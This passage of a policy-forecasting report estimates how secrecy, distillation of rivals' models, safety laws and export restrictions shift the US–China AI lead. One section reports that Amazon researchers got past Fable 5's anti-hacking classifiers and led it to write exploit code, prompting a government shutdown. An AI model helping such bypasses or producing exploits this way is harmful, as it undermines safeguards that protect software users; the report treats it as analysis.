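Secrecy also reduced later work on the same ideas. Among applicants outside the government's main war research programme, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than patents that officials had reviewed but left open. Secret patents filed in 1945 were 6.4 points more likely to be cited, as you'd expect of important inventions. The 13-point difference is the estimated effect of the 1940 patents' longer secrecy. It came mostly from a shortage of citing patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so inventors seem to have lost a round of follow-on work but not the ideas themselves.

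Contractors in the war research programme showed no such loss. They could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, and they had the government as a customer.

Companies without that customer often left the fields where they had received secrecy orders. A company with orders on all of its patent applications in a field, rather than almost none, was about 40 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–1950, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small companies reacted more than large ones. Secrecy also hurt sales, at least at the chemical company Du Pont. Its product catalogues included about a tenth of the new chemical terms from patents that officials had never reviewed, but almost none of those from secret patents in 1944 or 1946. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

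Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, because some companies may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. The total effect of the secrecy orders on American technology is also unknown. It may have been small, since the fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

### How far the wartime result applies to AI

Of the effects of the wartime secrecy orders, the loss of follow-on work applies best to AI, because researchers can't build on a method they have never seen, whether their government or a rival company is hiding it. But the loss is probably smaller in AI. Rivals tend to match a major advance within about a year, while the wartime orders delayed patents filed in 1940 by an extra two and a half years on average.

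Gross's findings on commercial losses don't apply well to secrecy that companies choose. OpenAI sold access to o1 without explaining how it had trained the model, while wartime inventors often couldn't sell their inventions. A government order that stopped an AI company from both publishing and selling would be much closer to what Gross studied, and his results suggest that small developers would suffer most.

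Secrecy hasn't obviously slowed recent AI progress. Estimates of algorithmic progress for 2023 to 2025, when the leading companies published little, are higher than the threefold rate in section 2. This is weak evidence that secrecy does little to slow research, because research spending rose sharply over the same period, and methods might have improved even faster if companies had published them.

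A forecaster should adjust only for a change in secrecy, as with the lead in section 6. If the four developers in the example went from publishing half of their findings to publishing none, 12 months of work would take 14.6. Companies already publish little and most secrets leak eventually, so more secrecy would probably delay research by less than that, perhaps by a month for each year it lasts.

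### Legal tools

Governments can also make AI research secret by law. Barnett and Scher list several precedents for this and treat its drawbacks as an open research question.

| Tool | What it covers | Likely effect on AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Information that the government owns or controls, including contractors' work for it | Staff need security clearances, which usually exclude foreign citizens |
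| Secrecy order | A patent application whose disclosure might harm national security | The applicant can't publish, but companies that don't patent their methods avoid the order |
| Deemed-export rule | Release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States | Some foreign staff need a licence before they can work with it |
| "Born secret" doctrine | Certain nuclear information, from the moment anyone creates it | If extended to AI, independent researchers could break the law by making a discovery |

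Patent secrecy orders probably matter least. The patent office still issues them under a 1951 law, but Gross counts only 1,171 among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, about one in 5,000. AI developers can also keep a training method as a trade secret instead of patenting it.

Deemed-export rules could slow a company much sooner because they apply to people it already employs, as did the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. If a company has to move foreign researchers off its most important work, it loses their knowledge as well as their time. Some of them may take that knowledge to a rival abroad.

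### A single secret national project

The most extreme form of secrecy would be a single government project that took over the country's frontier AI research and published nothing. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, examines whether Western governments should set up such a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It concludes that the effect on speed is unclear, because pooled compute would speed research up but bureaucracy and a loss of innovation would slow it down.

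If three equal companies pooled their compute in one project, it would have three times as many chips as each company had before. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that is a one-off gain of about five months. If the leading company already owned half of the chips, the gain would be only about three months. The government could also spend more than the companies do. According to Barnett and Scher, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program each cost about half a percent of American GDP in their peak years, which would be roughly $150 billion a year now. But if the project stopped selling its models, some of that money would have to replace revenue from customers.

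A merger should also reduce duplicated work, since the former rivals could share their findings. Strict security would undo part of this gain, because the compartments that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe let each researcher know only part of the work. Four teams that can't talk to each other may repeat one another's experiments, just as four companies do, unless a manager who can see all the work intervenes.

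Security clearances would shrink the staff. Suppose the project wants to double its researchers every year but has to wait six months for each new recruit's clearance. The delay leaves it with about 30% fewer researchers at any time. If researchers and compute carry equal weight and substitute for each other moderately well, research effort falls by 16%, and a year's progress takes nearly 13 months. Losing foreign researchers would add to the shortage. This loss isn't inevitable, since the Manhattan Project employed many foreign-born scientists, and it should matter less as AI systems do more of the research. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a project run jointly by several governments, which could recruit from all their countries.

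The loss of competition is harder to measure and could matter more. For example, DeepMind and Google didn't appreciate how useful a model like GPT-3 would be until OpenAI, a separate company with different views, showed them. A national project could set up competing teams, but the same leaders would decide which team got the chips.

If bureaucracy and weaker competition together cut algorithmic progress from threefold to twofold a year, the project would lose its five-month jump in about two years and eight months. A reorganisation that stopped work for five months would erase it immediately. Pooling therefore looks most useful for a short final push and least useful if advanced AI is still many years away.

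A faster American project might not have a longer lead. Forethought expects that China would respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal model weights, and it doubts that centralising would make the United States much more likely to build advanced AI first. China may also have more to gain from pooling its chips, which are split among more companies. By the same arithmetic, merging six equal developers would gain almost eight months, compared with five for merging the three American companies.

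## Learning from a rival's model outputs

Secrecy protects a developer's methods, but anyone who buys access to its models can collect their answers and train another model on them. The US government believes this practice, called distillation, is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, according to an official quoted in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. If so, the countermeasures American developers introduced in 2026 should widen the gap again, and Chinese developers should progress more slowly when American developers release less.

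### What the student learns

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) calls the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Toner runs a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

The student's developer sends the teacher many questions and saves the answers. Training then adjusts the student's parameters, token by token, to make the teacher's answers more likely. The student learns what a good result looks like from the answers alone. If they include the teacher's reasoning, it also learns how to split a problem into steps, check them and give up on an approach that isn't working. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, distils its cheap Gemini Flash models from larger ones.

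Distillation saves compute mainly by replacing some reinforcement learning. American developers now spend more than half of their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 200 attempts, and each attempt takes 20,000 tokens, it generates an average of 4 million tokens for each success it can learn from. A teacher model can supply a worked solution in 20,000 tokens. After training on enough of these solutions, the student model might succeed once in five attempts, which would make its own reinforcement learning far more productive.

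*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, describes this cycle and adds that a teacher model can create practice tasks, clean training data and grade a student model's work. All of this uses the teacher's chips, leaving the follower's own chips free for other work.

A student model still needs compute for training and must itself be large enough. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that the student's final ability depends partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and partly on the compute available to train it. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-R1 with versions of Alibaba's Qwen models trained on R1's outputs.

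| Model | Parameters used per token | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

### Why catching up is easier than overtaking

Every student in the table scored below its teacher. A student has no correct solution to copy on problems the teacher fails, and it may also copy the teacher's mistakes. Surpassing the teacher requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, thinks developers need anyway to build models that reason well across many kinds of task.

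A student model can still outperform its teacher on some tasks. Its developer can run code the teacher writes, keep only the answers that work, and then continue training with reinforcement learning. A White House memo of April 2026 said that models from unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1.

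Some Chinese executives see distillation as a trap. *The Imitation Trap*, an article in the newsletter AI Under Heaven, describes how ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that by copying Claude, ByteDance could at best keep closing the gap and would hardly be able to surpass it. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that without more originality "China will forever be a follower."

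Epoch AI points out that catching up makes it easier to overtake a rival later. A developer could take the lead with one big discovery of its own if it were four months behind, but probably not if it were two years behind.

### The scale alleged, and the replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that it judged to be distillation attempts. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them, mostly on agentic coding, according to ChinaTalk. Anthropic later claimed that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, according to 80,000 Hours. In September, Anthropic put the total for five Chinese companies at over 180 million in five months. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that federal agencies accused six Chinese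 companies of training on American models.

Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges in the February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is a lot of data for distillation, since Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. But the message counts may exaggerate how much the companies learned, because an AI agent can exchange dozens of messages with its user on a single coding task. Anthropic also classified the exchanges itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses and wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation.

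Reuters found evidence that doesn't depend on American companies. Its November 2026 review covered more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, The Straits Times reports. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for instance, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages. The documents show that distillation has spread from academic research into ordinary industrial use, but they provide much less evidence about how far China's flagship models depend on it.

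A shortage of data is part of the motive. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax trained on rivals' outputs because independent developers struggle to get good training data. That explanation fits the later accusation against Alibaba less well, because Alibaba is a much larger company.

Alibaba and Shanghai Jiao Tong University did not respond to Reuters, and Moonshot had already denied distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. At a July meeting in Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no specific commitments. An article from Fudan University argues that American policy has turned a technical practice into a political and security issue. Chinese researchers also point out that American developers built their own models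 on text they took freely from the internet. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported in September that China had threatened countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

Beijing encourages distillation in general as a way to put cheap models into factories, though the documents Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to distil American models. Chinese developers have asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs.

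### How many months distillation is worth

The most quoted estimate, from the Institute for Progress, is that distillation roughly halves the gap that compute alone would predict (see section 2), from 13 months to six and a half. Quadrupling the follower's chips would have about the same effect. According to ChinaTalk, the institute calibrated its estimate against evidence such as the R1 student models in the table above.

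Both figures rest on large assumptions. The 13-month prediction assumes that the leading American developers have 16 times as much compute, and it falls to about ten months if the true ratio is 8. The other estimate relies on the R1 experiments, which differ from what Chinese developers are accused of doing. DeepSeek distilled its own model into small ones, with access to all of its reasoning. Anthropic's rivals would have only a closed model's answers, and would use them to improve much larger models that may already be good. The estimate equals the difference between the predicted lead and the observed one, but the experiments leave so much room for judgement that this agreement isn't strong confirmation.

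How much is left for distillation to explain depends heavily on how one measures the observed lag. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* cites Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, who found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The table uses nine months for the lag on private tests, plus the two months allowed in section 2 for American developers holding models back.

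| How the lag is measured | Observed lag | Left to explain, if compute alone predicts 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests, by release date | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Public tests, corrected for holding back | 9 months | 4 months |
| Private tests, by release date | 9 months | 4 months |
| Private tests, corrected for holding back | 11 months | 2 months |

The last column also has to cover other kinds of help from the leader. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after the way a cyclist rides in another's slipstream. Followers can buy datasets and practice environments months after the leaders do, at a fraction of the price, and they hear about methods the leaders have already tested. ChinaTalk's author therefore thinks that American advances as a whole are worth somewhat more than six and a half months to China.

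Epoch AI based its own estimate on experiments. On the science test, distilling R1 saved a student model several times the compute of its initial training. On a mathematics test, it saved a hundred times or more. A difference this large suggests that narrow results are a bad guide to distillation's overall effect. Olmo 3, an open model, is a broader example. It beat others of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch guesses, without much confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. If "severalfold" means three to six times, section 2's lag formula gives five to eight months, which is compatible with the Institute for Progress's estimate.

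Toner told senators that distillation clearly helps but that several other factors are "at least as important", including Chinese researchers' own innovations and the theft of secrets by other means. She thinks public information doesn't show how much distillation contributes. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the AI researcher Michiel Bakker called its results "impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

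These views conflict with the institute's estimate less than they seem to. Without good engineers, its own algorithms and a few million chips, China would be years behind, and no amount of distillation would narrow the gap to seven months. Distillation could matter less than any of these and still have shortened the gap by a few months.

Researchers are unlikely to run an experiment to measure how much distillation helps Chinese models. As CNAS explains, they would have to train the same Chinese flagship model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing test scores doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models are closest to American ones in coding and science, where distillation probably works best, but a company short of chips would choose to work on those skills even without distillation.

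A reasonable central estimate seems to be about four months, with a range of one to seven months. The low end allows for a smaller compute gap and for models that do better on public tests than in actual use.

### What countermeasures can achieve, and what they cost

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated systems to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic reports early evidence that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. OpenAI hired testers to try to recover its models' hidden reasoning, and says their success rate fell from 54% to under 1%.

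A 90% cut from 180 million messages leaves 18 million, slightly more than the total that caused alarm in February. Even a 99% cut would leave 1.8 million messages, containing 17 to 45 billion tokens at Lambert's rate, several times what it takes to distil R1. Each message should be worth less without the reasoning, though. These figures cover only what Anthropic can see on its own service.

Hiding reasoning should also protect some skills better than others. If a model answers a hard mathematics question with a single number, most of the value to a rival is in the reasoning. But a customer who pays for software must receive the code, and usually sees the actions the model took to write it. A rival developer can test that code and train on whatever works. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers have benefited most in agentic coding, which is also the skill that matters most for automating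 AI research.

Toner warns that stricter detection of distillation will probably flag ordinary customers by mistake. Anthropic now charges for requests that Claude refuses on suspicion of distillation, so a wrongly suspected customer could pay for nothing. The company might give up 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic can afford that more easily than a smaller developer could.

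The restrictions also affect how American developers rank against each other. American companies that obey OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms can't train competing models on GPT or Claude without permission, but they can learn from Chinese open-weight models. For example, the American developer Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Sequoia is an investor and wants frontier developers to sell training rights to Western companies. If Chinese developers fall behind, American companies that learn from their models will also lose a good source of training data.

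Sanctions can make a company's next distillation campaign riskier, but they can't recover data it already has. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction covert, industrial-scale distillers and put them on the Entity List. The threat may already have had some effect, since one news report attributed ByteDance's ban on distillation to fear of the White House. A company with large foreign businesses has much to lose from sanctions. The threat probably deters Zhipu less, since it was already on the Entity List and kept releasing strong models.

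Countermeasures also have to work against nearly every Chinese developer to slow China as a whole. CNAS notes that once one developer has learned a skill from Claude and released an open-weight model, the others can distil that model freely.

#### The signs of autumn 2026

The limited evidence so far is consistent with the countermeasures working. Zhipu missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and a source partly blamed the new safeguards. By the end of that month, Ahmed reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, and attributed this to export controls and immature Chinese chips as well as the crackdown on distillation. The remote-access rule also took effect in those weeks, so it's impossible to tell from one late model which restriction mattered.

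ByteDance may offer a better test. It stopped distilling rivals' models in July, months before the rule, and has more chips than most Chinese developers. Hindustan Times reports that Zhang admitted the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind, which is good evidence that distillation had helped. If its next models trail Alibaba's by several months, forecasters should raise their estimate of what distillation contributes, although ByteDance may differ from its rivals in other ways.

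Comparing Chinese models' performance across skills would also help separate the causes. A chip shortage should hurt them fairly broadly, while hidden reasoning should make them lose ground in mathematics and science before coding. In either case, the full effect will take time to appear, because developers can keep using the answers they collected before August.

### When the leader stops releasing

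A follower can distil a model only after it can use it. If the leader keeps a new model to itself for longer, for safety tests or any other reason, the follower starts learning from it later. But there is a limit to how much this can add to the lead, since the follower would eventually reach the same capability through its own work. As a simple approximation,

> true lag = the smaller of (time held back + time the follower needs after release) and (lag on the follower's own resources)

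Suppose the follower needs seven months after a model's release to match it, and would be 13 months behind without distillation. The 13 months are the present true lag of about nine months plus the four months that distillation saves. The last column shows the lag outsiders would measure if the follower releases its own models immediately.

| Leader holds each model back for | True lag | Lag by public release date |
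|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 4 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 8 months | 13 months | 5 months |
| 14 months | 13 months | the follower appears to lead by 1 month |

Moving from two months to eight adds four months to the true lead, not six. The follower slows down during the change. If the change took a year, the follower would make only eight months of progress in that time, then keep pace with the leader again. Meanwhile the public gap would shrink, so newspapers might report that China was catching up while it was falling further behind.

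ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion. If distillation and other ways of following American developers gain China about six months, American developers that hold their models back for an extra six months also deprive Chinese developers of about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the two countries' best available models might therefore change very little.

The result depends on what every leading developer does. Anthropic can't slow followers much by withholding a model if OpenAI releases an equally good one a month later, because followers can learn from whichever is available. Ideas leaked from inside companies would also keep spreading. If distillation saves followers only one month, longer release delays would add almost nothing to the lead.

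Holding back releases also differs from slowing development. A leader that delays its releases can keep improving its models in private. If it stops improving them, the follower no longer gets better models to learn from, but it still has its own chips and researchers. It will continue to advance at the slower pace those allow, and will pass the leader if the halt lasts long enough.

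## What safety rules and access restrictions delay, and for whom

A government can regulate an AI model during training, at release, or once customers are using it. Only rules on training directly change when a capability first exists, because the developer already has the model by the time rules on release or access apply.

Rules on release can still slow development indirectly. Suppose a developer has to wait 30 days for a review after it finishes training a model. It can start its next training run in the meantime, so the next model isn't late, but the developer loses a month of sales. If those sales would have been 5% of its revenue for the year, and it buys 5% less compute as a result, then by section 2's formula, it would fall about a week behind schedule. The delay would be longer if researchers had to stop work to answer reviewers' questions, or couldn't use the new model themselves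 until the review ended.

### How long each law can hold a model back

The European Union's AI Act, which many people consider the strictest AI law, doesn't require permission to train or launch a model and sets no waiting period. For models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the delay is however long the required testing and reporting take. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had enforcement powers, including the power to order a model off the EU market. Such an order could last indefinitely, but customers elsewhere could keep using the model.

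American states have passed similar laws, which mostly take up developers' staff time. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and, at launch, a report on each new model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same revenue test. Illinois legislators passed a bill in May 2026, SB 315, that also requires incident reports.

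President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary pre-release review of AI models. The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models have enough hacking skill to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners". The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the order sets no waiting period between that and a general release. It also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The White House announced on 3 August that the testing framework was final but did not disclose the document, the tests or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang,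 2026). It still had not published the framework on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gives some idea of how long access restrictions can delay a model. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to release it first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed but said the process should not become the long-term default, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). About 20 companies got access on 26 June, and OpenAI planned a general release "in the coming weeks".

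Congress may make reviews compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November that would give the NSA 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before launch, which could take longer than the review. They could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, which it might, because it has few people to test models. The Commerce Department's testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

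China requires every AI service open to the public to pass a security assessment and file with the country's internet regulator before launch. More than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026).

| Rule | Acts on | Whom it binds | Delay it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Release in the EU | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | Time for testing, or longer if the Commission orders a withdrawal |
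| California and New York laws | Release | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue | Time to prepare documents |
| Illinois bill | Incidents after release | Frontier developers | None directly |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | Release | Volunteers with strong hacking models | Up to 30 days, plus a limited release of no set length |
| American AI Security Act (a bill) | Release | Developers of covered models | Up to 60 days, plus any required changes |
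| China's filing rule | Public launch in China | Providers of public AI services | Until the regulator accepts the filing |
| Export directive of 12 June 2026 | Access | Anthropic | 18 days, as it turned out |

None of these rules requires a developer to stop training. The FRONTIER Act, another bill in Congress, is the most likely to affect development itself. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), a new version would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Audits alone wouldn't stop that work, but they might give a regulator reason to stop it.

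### How the government took Fable 5 offline

The details of the June directive, introduced in section 1, give a forecaster some idea of when a government might do this again.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around these safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on a call about another matter. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), they told him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies called officials.

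*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a company source who said that at 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. The letter barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Many customers had built the models into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company could violate such an order if its systems automatically sent a foreign employee's request to a restricted model.

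#### The dispute over the weakness

Amazon's method got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask.

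A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it. White House officials called the controls a last resort after hours of talks, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). They also thought no other model was as dangerous as Mythos. Anthropic's tests don't fully answer that concern, because they show only that this method revealed nothing special and don't rule out that another method could.

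The weakness was probably not the only reason for the order. A source cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The chance of another such order therefore probably depends on whom a developer gives access to, as well as how well its safeguards work.

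Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity. It also promised government testers earlier access to its models and a significant amount of compute.

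No court ruled on the order before it ended. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground" because Congress didn't write the underlying powers for models that customers reach only over the internet. A company might therefore challenge a second order instead of complying, which would make it harder to predict how long that order would last.

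### What the shutdown cost in access and in lead

| Who lost access | To what | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Fable 5 | About 18 days |
| Approved American organisations | Mythos 5 | 14 days |
| Foreign partners | Mythos 5 | Still waiting on 30 June |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Both | Up to 18 days |

These losses of access shorten a developer's lead by less time than they last. They affected Anthropic's next models most directly through staff who lost access. Up to 70% of technical staff at leading American developers are foreign-born, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, though many of them may be US citizens. If the new models make research 20% faster than Anthropic's older ones do, and every researcher lost them for the full 18 days, the company would have lost about three days of progress. Negotiating with the government and building the new classifier also took some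 of its engineers' time, perhaps a few more days' worth.

While Fable 5 was offline, followers also lost the chance to collect its answers for distillation. A Chinese developer that depended on those answers might have lost up to 18 days, although it could still use older models and any answers it had already saved. On balance, the outage could therefore have widened or narrowed the gap between the United States and China, but the change was almost certainly too small to detect on an index with an error of several months for each model. The published lag would not have changed, because it is measured from a model's first release.

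Chinese companies took commercial advantage of the shutdown. Zhipu (Z.ai) announced GLM-5.2 within a day and advertised it as a model that any business could download and run anywhere. Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code the same day. AI Central's *Investor and Informant* reports that Zhipu's shares closed 33% higher the following Monday, which might help the company raise money for chips.

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and could not have been trained overnight, so it must have been nearly ready before the order. The announcement may still have been timed to follow the order, as Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest when they call the timing no coincidence. They also cite the growing use of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many companies' models, from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% among top models in 2026. Most of that growth came before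 the shutdown. The shutdown may have led some customers to leave, but the OpenRouter figures can't show how many.

### Restricted releases

Developers sometimes limit access themselves. The Indian Express's *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* explains that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it feared misuse. The company said the model had found severe vulnerabilities in "every major operating system and web browser". Anthropic gave it to 12 American technology and financial companies in April 2026, then to about 40 more software companies, so that they could fix their own software before attackers caught up. OpenAI has since restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra in a similar way.

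A restricted release changes who can use a capability, but the developer still has it. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February, and the limited launch did not stop them from using it to build its successors. A forecast of when this capability "arrives" therefore has to specify whether arrival means February (when it first existed), April (when the first partners got it) or June (when the public got Fable 5, with safeguards).

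A limited launch also affects which companies in the same country get ahead. Amazon and Microsoft were among the first 12 partners, and both build AI models of their own. If a restricted model is a good research tool and the terms allow it, they can use it for research months before a start-up can. A rival that isn't a partner can't buy access or distil the model, so it has to wait for a public version or build an equivalent.

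### Whether rules favour large companies

Complying with a safety law takes a smaller share of a large developer's resources than of a small one's. If compliance takes 50 researchers, that is 1% of the researchers at a company with 5,000 and 10% at a company with 500. If researchers and compute count equally toward research effort, and algorithmic progress is proportional to that effort, the smaller company's algorithms improve about 5% more slowly. It then falls about a week further behind for each year the law applies, while the larger company loses less than a day. This delay is small next to a gap of many months, and laws like California's reduce it by exempting small companies.

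Exempting small companies from rules can discourage them from growing. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied French companies, which face many extra labour rules once they have 50 employees. Using administrative data, they found a sharp drop in the share of innovating companies just below that size. These companies also innovated less than others when demand for their products grew, presumably because growing would have pushed them past the threshold. The rules had about the same effect as a 2.5% tax on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by around 5%. They discouraged small improvements much more than radical ones.

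That 5% probably overstates the effect on frontier AI. A French manufacturer with 49 employees may expect to stay near that size for years, so the threshold affects every decision to grow. An AI developer that doubles its revenue every year goes from $400 million to $500 million in about four months, and its investors wouldn't want it to stop there. The finding about radical innovation is also reassuring, because a few major advances seem to account for much of AI progress.

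Regulation can also favor large suppliers over small ones, as the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, did at first. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the suppliers of advertising, analytics and other technology to more than 27,000 popular websites. In the week after the law took effect in May 2018, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%. Most of this had faded by the end of the year, except among the advertising suppliers that regulators watched most closely.

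Business customers who are unsure what the law requires of AI may similarly prefer a supplier with a large legal department, even when a smaller one has an equally good model. That would gradually move revenue, and the compute it pays for, towards the largest companies. However, the GDPR study measured who sold technology to websites, not who invented it, so we can't use it to estimate how many months a small AI developer would lose.

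Compute thresholds have the opposite effect, because the leaders reach them first. By section 6's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10^25 operations to train and DeepSeek-V3 about 3 × 10^24. Both came out in 2024, but only Llama crossed the EU's threshold. If compute grows fivefold a year, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute crosses a fixed threshold about 21 months after the leader, and until then it avoids duties that the leader already has.

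### Whether rules hand the lead to rivals abroad

Whether restrictions at home let foreign competitors catch up depends on what they delay. A 60-day review before release doesn't stop an American developer from building its next model, so it wouldn't let a Chinese developer build one first. Opponents of regulation argue that restrictions do let competitors catch up. Danny Jenkins, who runs the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that anything that stops technology from developing will "leave the U.S. behind."

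Such a review might even lengthen the American lead. Under section 8's approximation, the true lag grows by two months if every leading American developer holds its models back for four months instead of two. This estimate leaves out lost sales, which could reduce American spending on compute if the reviews lasted long enough.

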